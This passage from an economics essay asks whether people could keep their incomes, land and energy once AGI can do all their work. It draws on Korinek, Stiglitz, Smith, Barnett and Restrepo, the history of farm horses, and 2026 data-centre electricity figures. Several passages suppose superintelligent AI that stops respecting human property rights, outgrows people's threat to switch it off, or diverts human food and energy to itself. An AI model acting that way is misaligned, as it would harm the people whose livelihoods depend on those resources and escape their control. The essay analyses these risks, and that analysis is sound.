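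Korinek's condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose humans own only a tenth of $T$ and rent it out to these machines. The human population then settles at about 4.8 units, because a tenth of the rent is a large income in such a productive economy. If humans refused to deal with machines and farmed their tenth themselves, it would support 0.1 units, a terrible fall but not extinction. But when machines do only 4 units of work, half of the rent supports only 0.93 units of humans. As machines improve, people can live on a smaller share, which agrees with Mohseni's formula, but they still have to keep that share.

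Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people would keep their land voluntarily. People may be less patient than machines, and a machine that can earn more from a piece of land can offer more for it than any human buyer. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest banning people from selling their holdings to AI, which would create a kind of human "reservation". For energy, which people use up, they propose permanent rights to a continuing supply. Another possibility is to give people an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. A ban on sales would restrict the property rights that Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs.

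The exception for separate resources looks much weaker. It requires machines to have no use for any of the fixed factors behind human consumption. An AI that ran only on sunlight would still need land for its solar panels. Schmidhuber's AIs, which leave for space, come closest to meeting the condition. Korinek also says in his 2024 paper that high land prices may eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth, but people would have to pay those prices too before the machines left.

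If machines needed human labour, they would have a reason to keep people alive even without goodwill or law. As the number of people fell, their labour would become scarcer and better paid, until enough of them could afford to live. However, this would protect only as many people as the machines needed, which might be very few.

It is also hard to think of any work an AGI would need people for. Korinek's 2024 paper lists jobs that might remain after AGI, including therapy, childcare, sport and religious services. People want these from other people, but a machine would not need them. He also suggests that only humans can be the final judges of whether an AI's behaviour fits human values. That is also a service to people, and an AI would need it only if people had the power to require it.

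AI's dependence on people for maintenance may be the best candidate for protecting them from replacement. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, AI systems with the same software and hardware can all fail together. If only people can restart them, a falling human population leaves more of them out of action, which reduces the harm they do to people. Under the model's assumptions, AI then cannot drive human numbers to zero. But systems that can repair themselves have an advantage over those that need people to restart them. Once self-repair becomes productive enough, natural selection favours investing in it, and the protection disappears.

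### The zero-sum transfer inside a growing economy

Korinek and Stiglitz's paper also explains why machines can hurt workers while making the economy richer. Suppose 100 workers use 100 units of capital, meaning buildings and equipment, and output is the square root of the product of the two numbers. Output is then 100, split equally between the workers and the owners of capital. Adding one machine that does the same job as a worker raises output by about 0.5, and the machine's owner receives about that much. Because labour is now less scarce relative to capital, the 100 workers together lose about 0.25 and the owners of capital gain about 0.25.

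The match between that loss and that gain is not a coincidence. Let output be $F(K, H+M)$, where $K$ is capital, $H$ is human labour and $M$ is machine labour. Assume that doubling every input doubles output. A theorem of Leonhard Euler's then implies that paying each input its marginal product uses up the whole of output:

$$(H+M)F_L + KF_K = F.$$

$F_L$ and $F_K$ are the marginal products of labour and capital. Adding a little more machine labour increases the right-hand side at the rate $F_L$. On the left, the new machine's own pay contributes $F_L$, and the changes in everyone else's pay contribute two further terms. The two sides can remain equal only if those terms cancel:

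$$(H+M)F_{LL} + KF_{KL} = 0.$$

The first term is the fall in the pay of existing labour, and the second is the rise in the income of capital. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore say that the machine shifts income from labour to other factors "in a zero-sum manner". Total income still rises, because the machine adds its marginal product to output. Somebody who earned an average wage and owned an average share of the capital would lose nothing from the transfer.

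The second of four observations is that if people can cheaply build more capital as well as more machines, the economy can keep growing even without new inventions. Capital can then keep pace with labour, so wages need not fall in the long run, although their share of income shrinks towards zero.

Korinek and Stiglitz's third observation, however, is that if production needs something that nobody can reproduce, such as land, that input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and its owners collect the gains. Workers can suffer even if factories need no land, because people need somewhere to live. Richer bidders take the homes near the centre of a city, and everyone else has a longer journey to work.

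Finally, they observe that somebody gains whatever the workers lose and the economy as a whole produces more, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If a government can tax the rents on fixed factors without discouraging production, it can arrange this compensation, and technology that replaces workers need not leave anybody worse off.

### Taxing land and other fixed factors

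A tax on wages may lead people to work less, and a tax on machines may lead companies to build fewer, but a tax on unimproved land does not reduce the amount of land. The American writer Henry George made land taxes famous in 1879, and economists have recommended them since.

In Korinek's model, such a tax can have the same effect as ownership. Suppose the economy is in the third row of the table, with 1 unit of humans and 2 of machines. If the government taxed away all the rent and paid it to people, machines would receive only their marginal product, as they do at the human peak. Human numbers would rise to 4/3 and machine numbers would fall to 2/3, regardless of who owned the land. Output would fall from 3 to 2. A land tax is not supposed to reduce output, but it does here because landowners in this model multiply when they are rich. People would have no reason to mind, since the lost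 output had been going to the upkeep of machines.

Real governments would find this harder. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, say that governments use such taxes much less than economic theory recommends, partly because rent is hard to separate from the ordinary return on an investment. They expect this problem to matter more as labour's share of income shrinks. Besides land, they suggest taxing radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and perhaps unique datasets. Rare earths illustrate the difficulty, because the known deposits are fixed but exploration may find more, and a heavy tax could discourage companies from looking.

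Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI owns all the capital. The AI spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest, and humans live entirely on taxes. There is no fixed factor, so the capital can grow indefinitely. If the government taxes too much now, there will be less to tax later. In the simplest version, the best tax rate depends only on how strongly people prefer having things sooner, and is about 4 percent a year. If the AI's capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, it would still grow by about 15 percent with it, and so would human incomes. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

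Even 11 percent would leave the AI with most of the resources, and people could still become rich. But the calculation assumes that an AI which owns everything would keep paying. Korinek and Stiglitz admit that their remedies depend on superintelligent AI respecting human property rights. While machines are only a little more intelligent than people, people might enforce those rights by threatening to switch the machines off. If the gap became too wide, they write, humans would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

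## Whether humans could go on living by work and trade

Land taxes and protected holdings would give people an income without work. But the first step of the optimistic argument is that humans can carry on as they do now if AI takes nothing they need. Most adults now live by selling their labour, so this step depends on what human labour would be worth once AGI could do the same work.

### Comparative advantage

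Optimism about wages usually rests on comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things by doing it than somebody else would, so even someone who is worse at every task can have one.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 deliveries in an hour, while a human can write one report or make one delivery. In the time it takes to make a delivery, the AI could write 5 reports but the human could write only 1, so the human should make the deliveries. An AI that needs 20 deliveries could spend an hour making them and write nothing. If it instead gives 20 people 3 reports each to make them, it can write 100 reports in that hour and keep 40. Each person gets 3 reports instead of the 1 they could have written. Both sides gain, even though the AI makes deliveries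 20 times as fast as a human.

This calculation assumes a fixed number of AIs. Now suppose owners can run as many copies as they like, and each copy uses two meals' worth of energy an hour. A copy that makes 20 deliveries an hour earns more than it costs as long as a delivery sells for more than a tenth of a meal. Owners therefore add copies until the price falls to a tenth of a meal. By the same reasoning, a report sells for a fiftieth of a meal. A delivery still trades for 5 reports, so the human still has a comparative advantage in deliveries and gets the best possible terms for them. But the human has to work ten hours for one meal, so three meals a day would take thirty hours of daily work.

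In general, if people and AIs both do a task, the hourly human wage is

$$w = c \times \frac{h}{a},$$

where $c$ is the price of an hour of AI work, and $h$ and $a$ are what a human and an AI produce in that hour. In the example, $w = 2 \times 1/20$. Wages fall if AI gets cheaper or better. They rise if food gets cheaper, because the AI's energy is then worth more meals. If farms learned to produce a meal with a tenth of the energy, the human would earn a whole meal an hour. There is a limit to this, however, because a meal has to contain enough energy to keep a person alive, whereas the energy an AI needs for an hour's work could go on falling for much longer.

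Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people can do useful work, but not that they can earn enough from it to live. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same objection and adds that the principle does not determine how many jobs there will be or who will get the gains.

### Smith's case for scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) thinks people could be well paid even if AI becomes better than humans at every task. AI needs computing power and people do not, so a shortage of computing power would limit only the number of AIs.

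Smith gives the example of a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 by seeing the same patient. The human should still see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine.

People also do well in the delivery example if chips are scarce. Suppose nobody can make more chips for now, and AI is so useful that an hour of its time rents for 100 meals. A delivery then sells for 5 meals, so a human courier easily earns enough to eat.

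Some readers objected that computing would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. Smith replied that it would still matter under any amount of abundance, because a richer society finds more uses for AI. He is right that there will always be a trade-off, because an AI that makes a delivery gives up writing 5 reports, however many copies exist. But the courier earns a good living only if an hour of AI time sells for far more than it costs to run another copy, and that can last only if something keeps people from making more chips.

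Smith cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not risen in the same way, so he infers that something other than energy makes computing expensive to produce. However, newer factories also produce far more computing power, so a rising cost per factory does not show that computing itself is getting harder to make.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an exchange of emails from 2024, the blogger Steve Newman asked why an overlord who cared only about wealth would keep people alive when it could use their food, housing and electricity to build more chip factories. He added that even if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, the overlord could keep building the previous kind. Smith agreed with that last point and said that whether the limit on computing would last depended on technology.

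Smith worries more about energy, because people and machines both need it. AI's owners might outbid people for it, as in Moravec's forecast, and Smith writes that it then "could make economic sense to starve human beings". He gives two precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and historians think growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith expects governments to step in before AI does anything similar.

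When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he put this worry first. He now wrote that AI using up the land and energy people need is a greater economic danger than AI taking everyone's job, and he called for some legal limit on data centres. Limiting their energy would support wages as a shortage of chips would, by keeping AI scarce and its time expensive. But the limit would have to be strict enough to keep the price of that time well above the cost of running another copy.

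By the end of their emails, Newman and Smith largely agreed that comparative advantage protects workers if nature or the law limits the number of AIs, and that without such a limit, a large part of the population could become destitute unless somebody shares out the wealth. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind, which AGI by definition could do.

Newman had already raised other objections in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. Patients may not want a human surgeon if an AI has a higher success rate. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. The jobs that suit people best may change faster than people can retrain.

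His most serious objection is that most jobs need something besides labour, and an AI would make better use of it. Suppose a delivery requires a van, which costs $r$ meals an hour to hire. An AI makes 20 deliveries with an hour of van time, so competition between AIs brings the price of a delivery to $(2+r)/20$ meals. A human makes one delivery in that hour and has to pay for the van, which leaves

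$$\frac{2+r}{20} - r.$$

This falls to zero when the van costs just over a tenth of a meal an hour. If it costs any more, the company would lose money even on a human who worked for nothing. This can happen even if vans are not in fixed supply, as long as they cost something.

### Barnett's argument about the whole economy

Matthew Barnett wrote the Epoch AI essay on how AGI could push wages below subsistence. He represents the economy by

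$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b} W^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

$Y$ is output and $A$ is the level of technology. $L$ is all human and AGI labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $W$ is land or some other fixed factor. The wage is labour's marginal product, which here is $aY/L$.

Barnett does not give values for the exponents. With illustrative values of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by 94 percent if AGI multiplies labour by a thousand while capital stays the same. Barnett thinks a smaller fall is possible in the short run, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling America's railways would be an enormous project.

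But AGIs could also build railways. If capital grows a thousandfold too, output grows about 500-fold and wages only halve. Doubling technology would then return wages to their original level.

With these exponents, land scarcity lowers wages only slowly as labour and capital grow. If labour and capital doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7 percent a year to keep wages steady. Without any new technology, a worker who earned 20 times their subsistence cost would fall to subsistence only after labour and capital had grown about ten-trillion-fold. If the exponent on land were 0.3, this would take only about 20,000-fold growth. The exponent could also rise over time if production cannot easily do without land, because landowners would then receive a larger share of output as land became scarcer.

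Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional AGI pushes wages down, even if capital keeps pace.

In a Malthusian economy with only humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long. AGI removes that floor if it can do a person's work on less energy than the person needs to live, because its owner can then profitably keep it running at a wage on which the person would starve.

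Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These figures allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and people's reluctance to trust AGIs with management and government. His calculation about 30,000 years shows only that progress must end eventually, so his forecast for the next century also depends on AGI making the economy grow very fast, which is possible. If labour and capital doubled every year for a century, the fixed supply of land would by itself cut wages about a thousandfold in the example.

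Barnett also stresses that wages are not the same as welfare, since people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity. He is broadly optimistic that they will. But he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and low wages would then leave them little to fall back on.

### Models with and without a fixed factor

Barnett's long-run forecast depends on a fixed factor, but wages can also collapse without one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines move up the ranking over time. Production needs every task, so machines make human labour more valuable as long as enough tasks remain that only people can do. When too few remain, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do,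 and a unit of labour then earns the same as a unit of capital.

They simulate four scenarios, none of which includes a fixed factor.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
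| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all of them | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With the values that Korinek and Suh use, the wage starts at about 1.4 and ends at 0.5 in both AGI scenarios. It would also be 0.5 if there were no machines, so the collapse wipes out all that machines had added to wages but does not push them any lower. The model does not specify whether people could live on a wage of 0.5. Nobody in it goes hungry, because a single household does all the work, owns all the capital and receives all the output, which eventually grows by 18 percent a year in the AGI scenarios.

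The outcome is worse when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor to the business-as-usual scenario, in the form of minerals that account for a tenth of output. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks will always require people. Labour stays scarce only if the number of machines grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking number of human tasks. Since the minerals are limited, each new machine adds less to output than the last, and investors eventually stop building them. The wage then settles at the return investors require on a unit of capital. With the values from the other simulations, that is 0.14 instead of 0.5.

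*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages, also without a fixed factor. Restrepo assumes that AGI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. An economy cannot keep growing unless it does more and more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do all of it. They may leave some supplementary work to people.

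In Restrepo's model, the delivery formula applies to every job, so a person earns at most what the computing power needed to replace them could produce. If no input is in fixed supply, each extra unit of computing power eventually adds as much output as the last, so neither its value nor wages fall towards zero.

Human work becomes a tiny part of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform $10^{54}$. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion brains would make up less than one part in $10^{26}$ of the total. If people stopped working, the drop in output would be too small to notice.

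In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt his assumptions that no factor of production is fixed and that computing power is unlimited. They write that rare earth minerals could hold back growth whatever AGI can do, and that Restrepo's result would hold only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also report that the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If computing stays expensive, people will keep their jobs for longer, for the reason Smith gives.

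### Whether people could trade among themselves

There is a simple argument that AI cannot make humanity poorer. People already feed, house and teach each other without AGI. If trading with AIs turned out badly, people could go back to trading among themselves, so they will accept only trades that leave them at least as well off as before.

Restrepo turns this self-sufficiency argument into a proof. If a small but representative group of workers moved into a zone without AGI and worked as people did before it existed, they would produce output worth their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been producing alongside AGI, which in a competitive market equals their new wages. If the old wages were higher, moving the workers would raise total output. But total output in a competitive market is already as large as possible, so the new wages must be at least as high as the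 old.

The proof concerns the total wages of all workers, so some could lose while others gain. It also compares an economy with AGI to one with no computing power at all. As Thompson and colleagues point out, workers today already benefit from partial automation, and it is unclear whether they would gain from completing it. For example, Korinek and Suh's wage of 0.5 equals what people would earn without machines, which satisfies the self-sufficiency argument, but it is about a third of what they earn at the start.

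The more serious gap concerns land. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Suppose a tenant farmer, working alone, grows four meals a day, pays one in rent and lives on the other three. A company then offers the landlord ten meals a day to cover the plot with solar panels. The farmer's skill and the soil are unchanged, but the farmer cannot pay ten meals in rent from a harvest of four. If the evicted farmer turns to delivery work, ten hours of it will buy one meal.

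A farmer who owned the plot could refuse the same offer and go on eating four meals a day, or accept it and eat ten. Restrepo argues similarly in a footnote that, even with scarce land, wages and rents taken together cannot fall, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". In the example, the total rises from four meals to more than ten. But Restrepo's "we" includes both landlords and tenants, and the tenant gets none of the increase.

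A self-sufficient human economy that fed billions would need its own mines, wells and power stations as well as farmland, because modern farms depend on fuel, fertiliser and machinery. Its members would also have to resist cheaper goods from outside, or its tailors and mechanics would lose their customers. The Old Order Amish, who trade mostly with each other and avoid much modern technology, may be the closest existing example of such an economy. They can live that way because their neighbours respect their property.

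The first step of the optimistic argument is therefore true only if "takes nothing" means that AI leaves people enough land and energy to support themselves, and doesn't seize, buy or rent what they need. Even then, people might have to live on rental income or grow their own food instead of working for wages, which would change how most of them live.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whom machines replaced. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*) and fell below 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture). The number of horses off the farms, in places such as cities and mines, fell even faster, from about 3.5 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

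In 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland and roughly 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960, their feed took up only 5 million acres of cropland. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

Tractors run on fuel, not oats, so horses lost this pasture to cattle rather than to engines. The number of cattle had nothing to do with the work horses used to do. Olmstead and Rhode think the freed land almost certainly pushed crop prices down, so rising feed prices do not explain the horses' decline. Smith also notes that calories became cheaper, and attributes the decline to the cost of stable space in cities and of the human time that horses required. By 1944, tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year in caring for animals.

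Scarcity still mattered, because if land and care had been free, farmers would have had less reason to get rid of idle horses. But horses competed with one rival for work and with others for land, which the usual picture of machines outbidding their predecessors leaves out. Farmers also decided how many horses to breed. In 1940, the number of horses and mules that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food was equal to only 6 percent of that year's decline in their population, which suggests that many farmers did not replace the animals that died. By 1956, the proportion had risen to almost half.

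Horses did keep a comparative advantage. Csorba found that farmers in 1956 still used them for light jobs such as planting and cultivating, mainly on small farms. About a third of farms had horses or mules that worked at least one day that year, but on two-thirds of those farms the animals worked fewer than ten days.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok has given three reasons why people should fare better than horses did. The first is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, so an engine was worth about the same number of horses at every task, whereas an AI might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists. People could then specialise in what AI is relatively bad at, and more AIs would make each person more productive.

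Engines were probably not such close substitutes, since horses find their own way, reproduce, and were still useful for planting long after tractors had taken over heavier work. More importantly, people may be unable to live by their work even if AI is an imperfect substitute for them. The AI in the delivery example does the work of 100 people when writing reports and 20 when making deliveries, and its human courier still cannot afford to eat. Tabarrok recognises that the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises.

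His second reason is that people can use new technology and capital, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. This ability has been very good for wages so far. But an AGI could drive the tractor too, and if it got more done in an hour of tractor time than a person could, the person would be in the same position as the courier who cannot afford a van.

Tabarrok had previously argued that something like AGI has already happened to less skilled workers. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought them into competition with millions of more capable people, and their own incomes rose. However, those competitors took about twenty years to raise and needed as much food as anyone else. A company could copy an AI in minutes and might run it on less energy than a person needs, so the comparison is weak evidence about a world where rivals can run on fewer resources than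 people need.

Tabarrok's remaining reason is that people own the AIs and will spend the profits on things that other people make. Korinek and Suh similarly find that if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. This is the best of the three arguments because it does not require people to be efficient. But it depends on human owners keeping their wealth and wanting enough human work to support everyone without wealth.

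Horses have also benefited from people liking them. Olmstead and Rhode cite a national survey that counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in 1999. Few of these can have been pulling ploughs. The total is higher than the number on farms in 1958, but less than a fifth of the number on farms in 1918.

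## Whether the Earth's resources are a fixed total

The tenant farmer who lost a plot to solar panels could not make another plot. According to step 4 of the optimistic argument, humanity as a whole need not suffer such losses, because production increases the total supply of resources. Whether that is true depends on the resource and on how long people can wait for more of it. For example, a new power station takes years to build, while a person without food may die within weeks.

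### Two readings of the human-Earth system

Scientists who study the climate and ecosystems often treat human activity and the planet as a coupled system, which they call the human-Earth system. People take energy, water and minerals from the planet and return heat and waste, which change what the planet can supply later. Both sides of the debate accept this, but they disagree about whether growth in one part of the system has to come at the expense of the rest.

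Steady-state economists, who want an economy that uses a constant flow of materials and energy, think the Earth's resources are a fixed total. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo expects a superintelligence to treat people much as people have treated other species. He writes that humans and their livestock now make up 95 percent of the mass of all mammals, and that an AI's search for materials and energy "could push us to the margins".

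One group of animals can crowd out another even while their total mass grows, as has happened among mammals. The biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled over the past 50,000 years, because farms support so many cattle and pigs, while the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was.

Degrowth advocates go further than steady-state economists and want rich countries to use fewer resources than they do now. Pueyo (2018) takes this view in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, and imagines an economy of competing firms that superintelligent AI has made extremely efficient. The firms would use whatever they saved to grow, so total resource use could rise, a rebound effect. Output might grow enormously, mostly in online services, while land and climate still limited the supply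 of food. If other industries then bid for what farms need, food would become so expensive that a small share of a huge income might not buy enough of it. Pueyo points to the role of biofuels made from crops in recent famines.

In Mohseni's formula, people need only a tenth of all resources once AI makes resources ten times as productive. A good objection is that the formula assumes AI improves every resource equally. If AI makes computing a thousand times as productive but farmland only twice as productive, people will still need half of the farmland.

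Scarcity can also work in people's favour, a possibility missing from the pessimistic argument. Pueyo observes that human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, whereas computers need rare ones that are getting harder to obtain. Machines might therefore stay expensive enough for firms to keep employing people, though he expects the pay to be very low. Rollo mentions the writer Michael Harvey, who hopes that limited resources will stop technology companies from merging humans with machines.

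The opposite view comes mainly from the economist Julian Simon. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that people want copper and oil only for what they do, such as carrying telephone calls or heating houses. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more, use less or find a substitute. Telephone companies have since replaced much of their copper cable with glass fibre, which carries far more calls.

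Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth explains why this process might continue. Ideas are non-rival, which means any number of factories can use the same recipe for glass fibre, whereas a tonne of copper can go into only one cable. A factory needs twice the materials to double its output with existing methods, but a better method gets more out of every tonne.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

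In 1980 Simon made a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) had predicted mass famine. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real prices of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

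Later work suggests that Simon was lucky with the timing of his bet. In *Luck or skill?*, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) applied the bet to other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metals were expensive in 1980, after the price rises of the 1970s, and an international agreement that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Prices that rise and fall from decade to decade are not what one would expect if the stock were steadily running out, but they don't support Simon's belief in ever-greater abundance either.

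The bet was also a fairly easy test, because population grew by only about a fifth in those ten years, whereas demand that grows by 15 percent a year quadruples in a decade.

Even if Simon was right about metals, substitution has a limit, because nothing can replace energy. Pueyo argues that very advanced technology would turn most material shortages into energy shortages, since with enough energy people could recover minerals that industry has scattered around the environment. Ideas can reduce the energy a task takes, but not to zero, so the total supply of energy matters more than the supply of any particular metal.

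### Shortages in 2026

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Some of this went to computing unrelated to AI. Data centres' total use was about 1.7 percent of the world's 28,600 TWh, a figure from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average increase of about 93 TWh a year. Demand from all users will grow by roughly 1,100 TWh a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres will account for about a twelfth of the increase.

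Their effect on prices is harder to work out, because new demand raises electricity prices in one way and lowers them in another. In many wholesale markets, every power station receives the price charged by the most expensive one running. Suppose a region's cheap stations charge 4 cents a kilowatt-hour (kWh) and can only just meet demand. If a new data centre means that an old station charging 6 cents must also run, customers pay 6 cents for all their electricity, including what comes from the cheap stations.

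But customers also pay for power lines, which cost about the same however much electricity they carry. If a grid costs $100 million a year and customers use a billion kWh, they pay 10 cents per kWh for the grid. If a data centre uses another billion kWh and pays the same rate as other customers, and the grid needs no new lines, the charge falls to 5 cents.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models the wholesale electricity market hour by hour. It estimates that data centres had raised American wholesale prices by 6.9 percent by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia, where they are unusually concentrated. In its preferred scenario, the national increase reaches 12.3 percent by 2028. About half of the extra money goes to power stations that would have been running anyway, like the cheap ones in the example. This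 half is a zero-sum transfer from customers to the stations' owners, who generate no extra electricity in return.

Estimates for household bills are lower. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1 percent between 2010 and 2024 (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). In a study of 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025, a team from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania attributed about 4 percent of the rise in household prices and about 15 percent of the rise in industrial prices to data centres (Nordqvist, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026).

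In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that data centres reduced the average household's rates by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, mainly by spreading fixed costs over more electricity. Comparing states directly could be misleading because companies may prefer to build where power is cheap, so the paper uses only the part of data-centre growth predicted by the length of motorway that planners had proposed for each state in 1947.

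This method works only if those motorways affect electricity prices in no other way, after allowing for population and income, which is a lot to assume. Two of the three authors also work for EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its funding from electricity companies. A small price increase seems more likely, but no estimate comes close to a price most people couldn't afford.

Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if companies cannot build new capacity fast enough. This is a worry in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations in advance for being available in a particular year. In July 2026 the auction price hit its cap while the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The auction secured about 138 gigawatts (PJM 2026).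 Data centres could add another 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038 (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The market's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). However, who pays and who goes without power is a political decision. PJM's board has proposed plans to cut power to data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

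Memory chips are an even clearer case of a short-run shortage. The IEA says a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need began within about six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027. The same few manufacturers also make the memory in phones and computers, so those may become more expensive. This would be a mild version of what Moravec predicted for food and land, since people don't need new phones to survive.

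AI's use of water and land is small by comparison. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and the power stations supplying them used considerably more. The United States withdraws over a trillion litres a day for all purposes. But water is expensive to move, so one large data centre can still strain the water supply of a town in a dry region.

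A square kilometre of solar farm in a sunny place generates roughly 0.1 TWh a year. Powering all the world's data centres in 2030 would take about 9,500 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.02 percent of the world's farmland.

In all these markets, the buyers are companies that people own and run. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. These companies, with their shareholders and customers, are competing against everyone else who wants electricity or memory, and poorer people may well lose. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study which found that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

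But no AI is buying electricity for purposes of its own, so these prices are evidence of how quickly supply can respond to new demand, not of how an AI with its own wealth would treat people. Companies also have to care about public opinion. Anthropic, for example, says it will cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause. An AI that did not depend on voters or customers might see no reason to make such a promise.

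### How supply responds over decades

Higher prices give companies a reason to build more. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, model 371 planned data-centre projects in Texas, which would need 38.9 GW by 2030. In one representative case, these projects would add 1.64 cents per kWh to what households pay, or 0.92 cents if companies could build new gas power stations nearby. New supply would therefore remove almost half of the price rise.

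How quickly this happens depends on the slowest part of the supply chain. Developers in the United States are planning gas power stations on the same sites as their data centres to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA doubts that manufacturers can deliver them quickly enough for on-site power to save time. The agency's satellite tracking showed that developers had begun clearing land or building for only about a fifth of these projects. A country may therefore have plenty of chips but too little electricity to run them. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect this sort of mismatch to be common, because new supplies of chips, electricity and water take different lengths of time to arrive.

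Efficiency is improving much faster than supply. According to the IEA, the energy that AI uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but data centres that specialise in AI used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures are right, AI did the equivalent of at least fifteen times as much work. Some of that work was new kinds of task, such as generating videos, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question. So far, electricity use has risen despite the gains in efficiency, which is the rebound that Pueyo describes.

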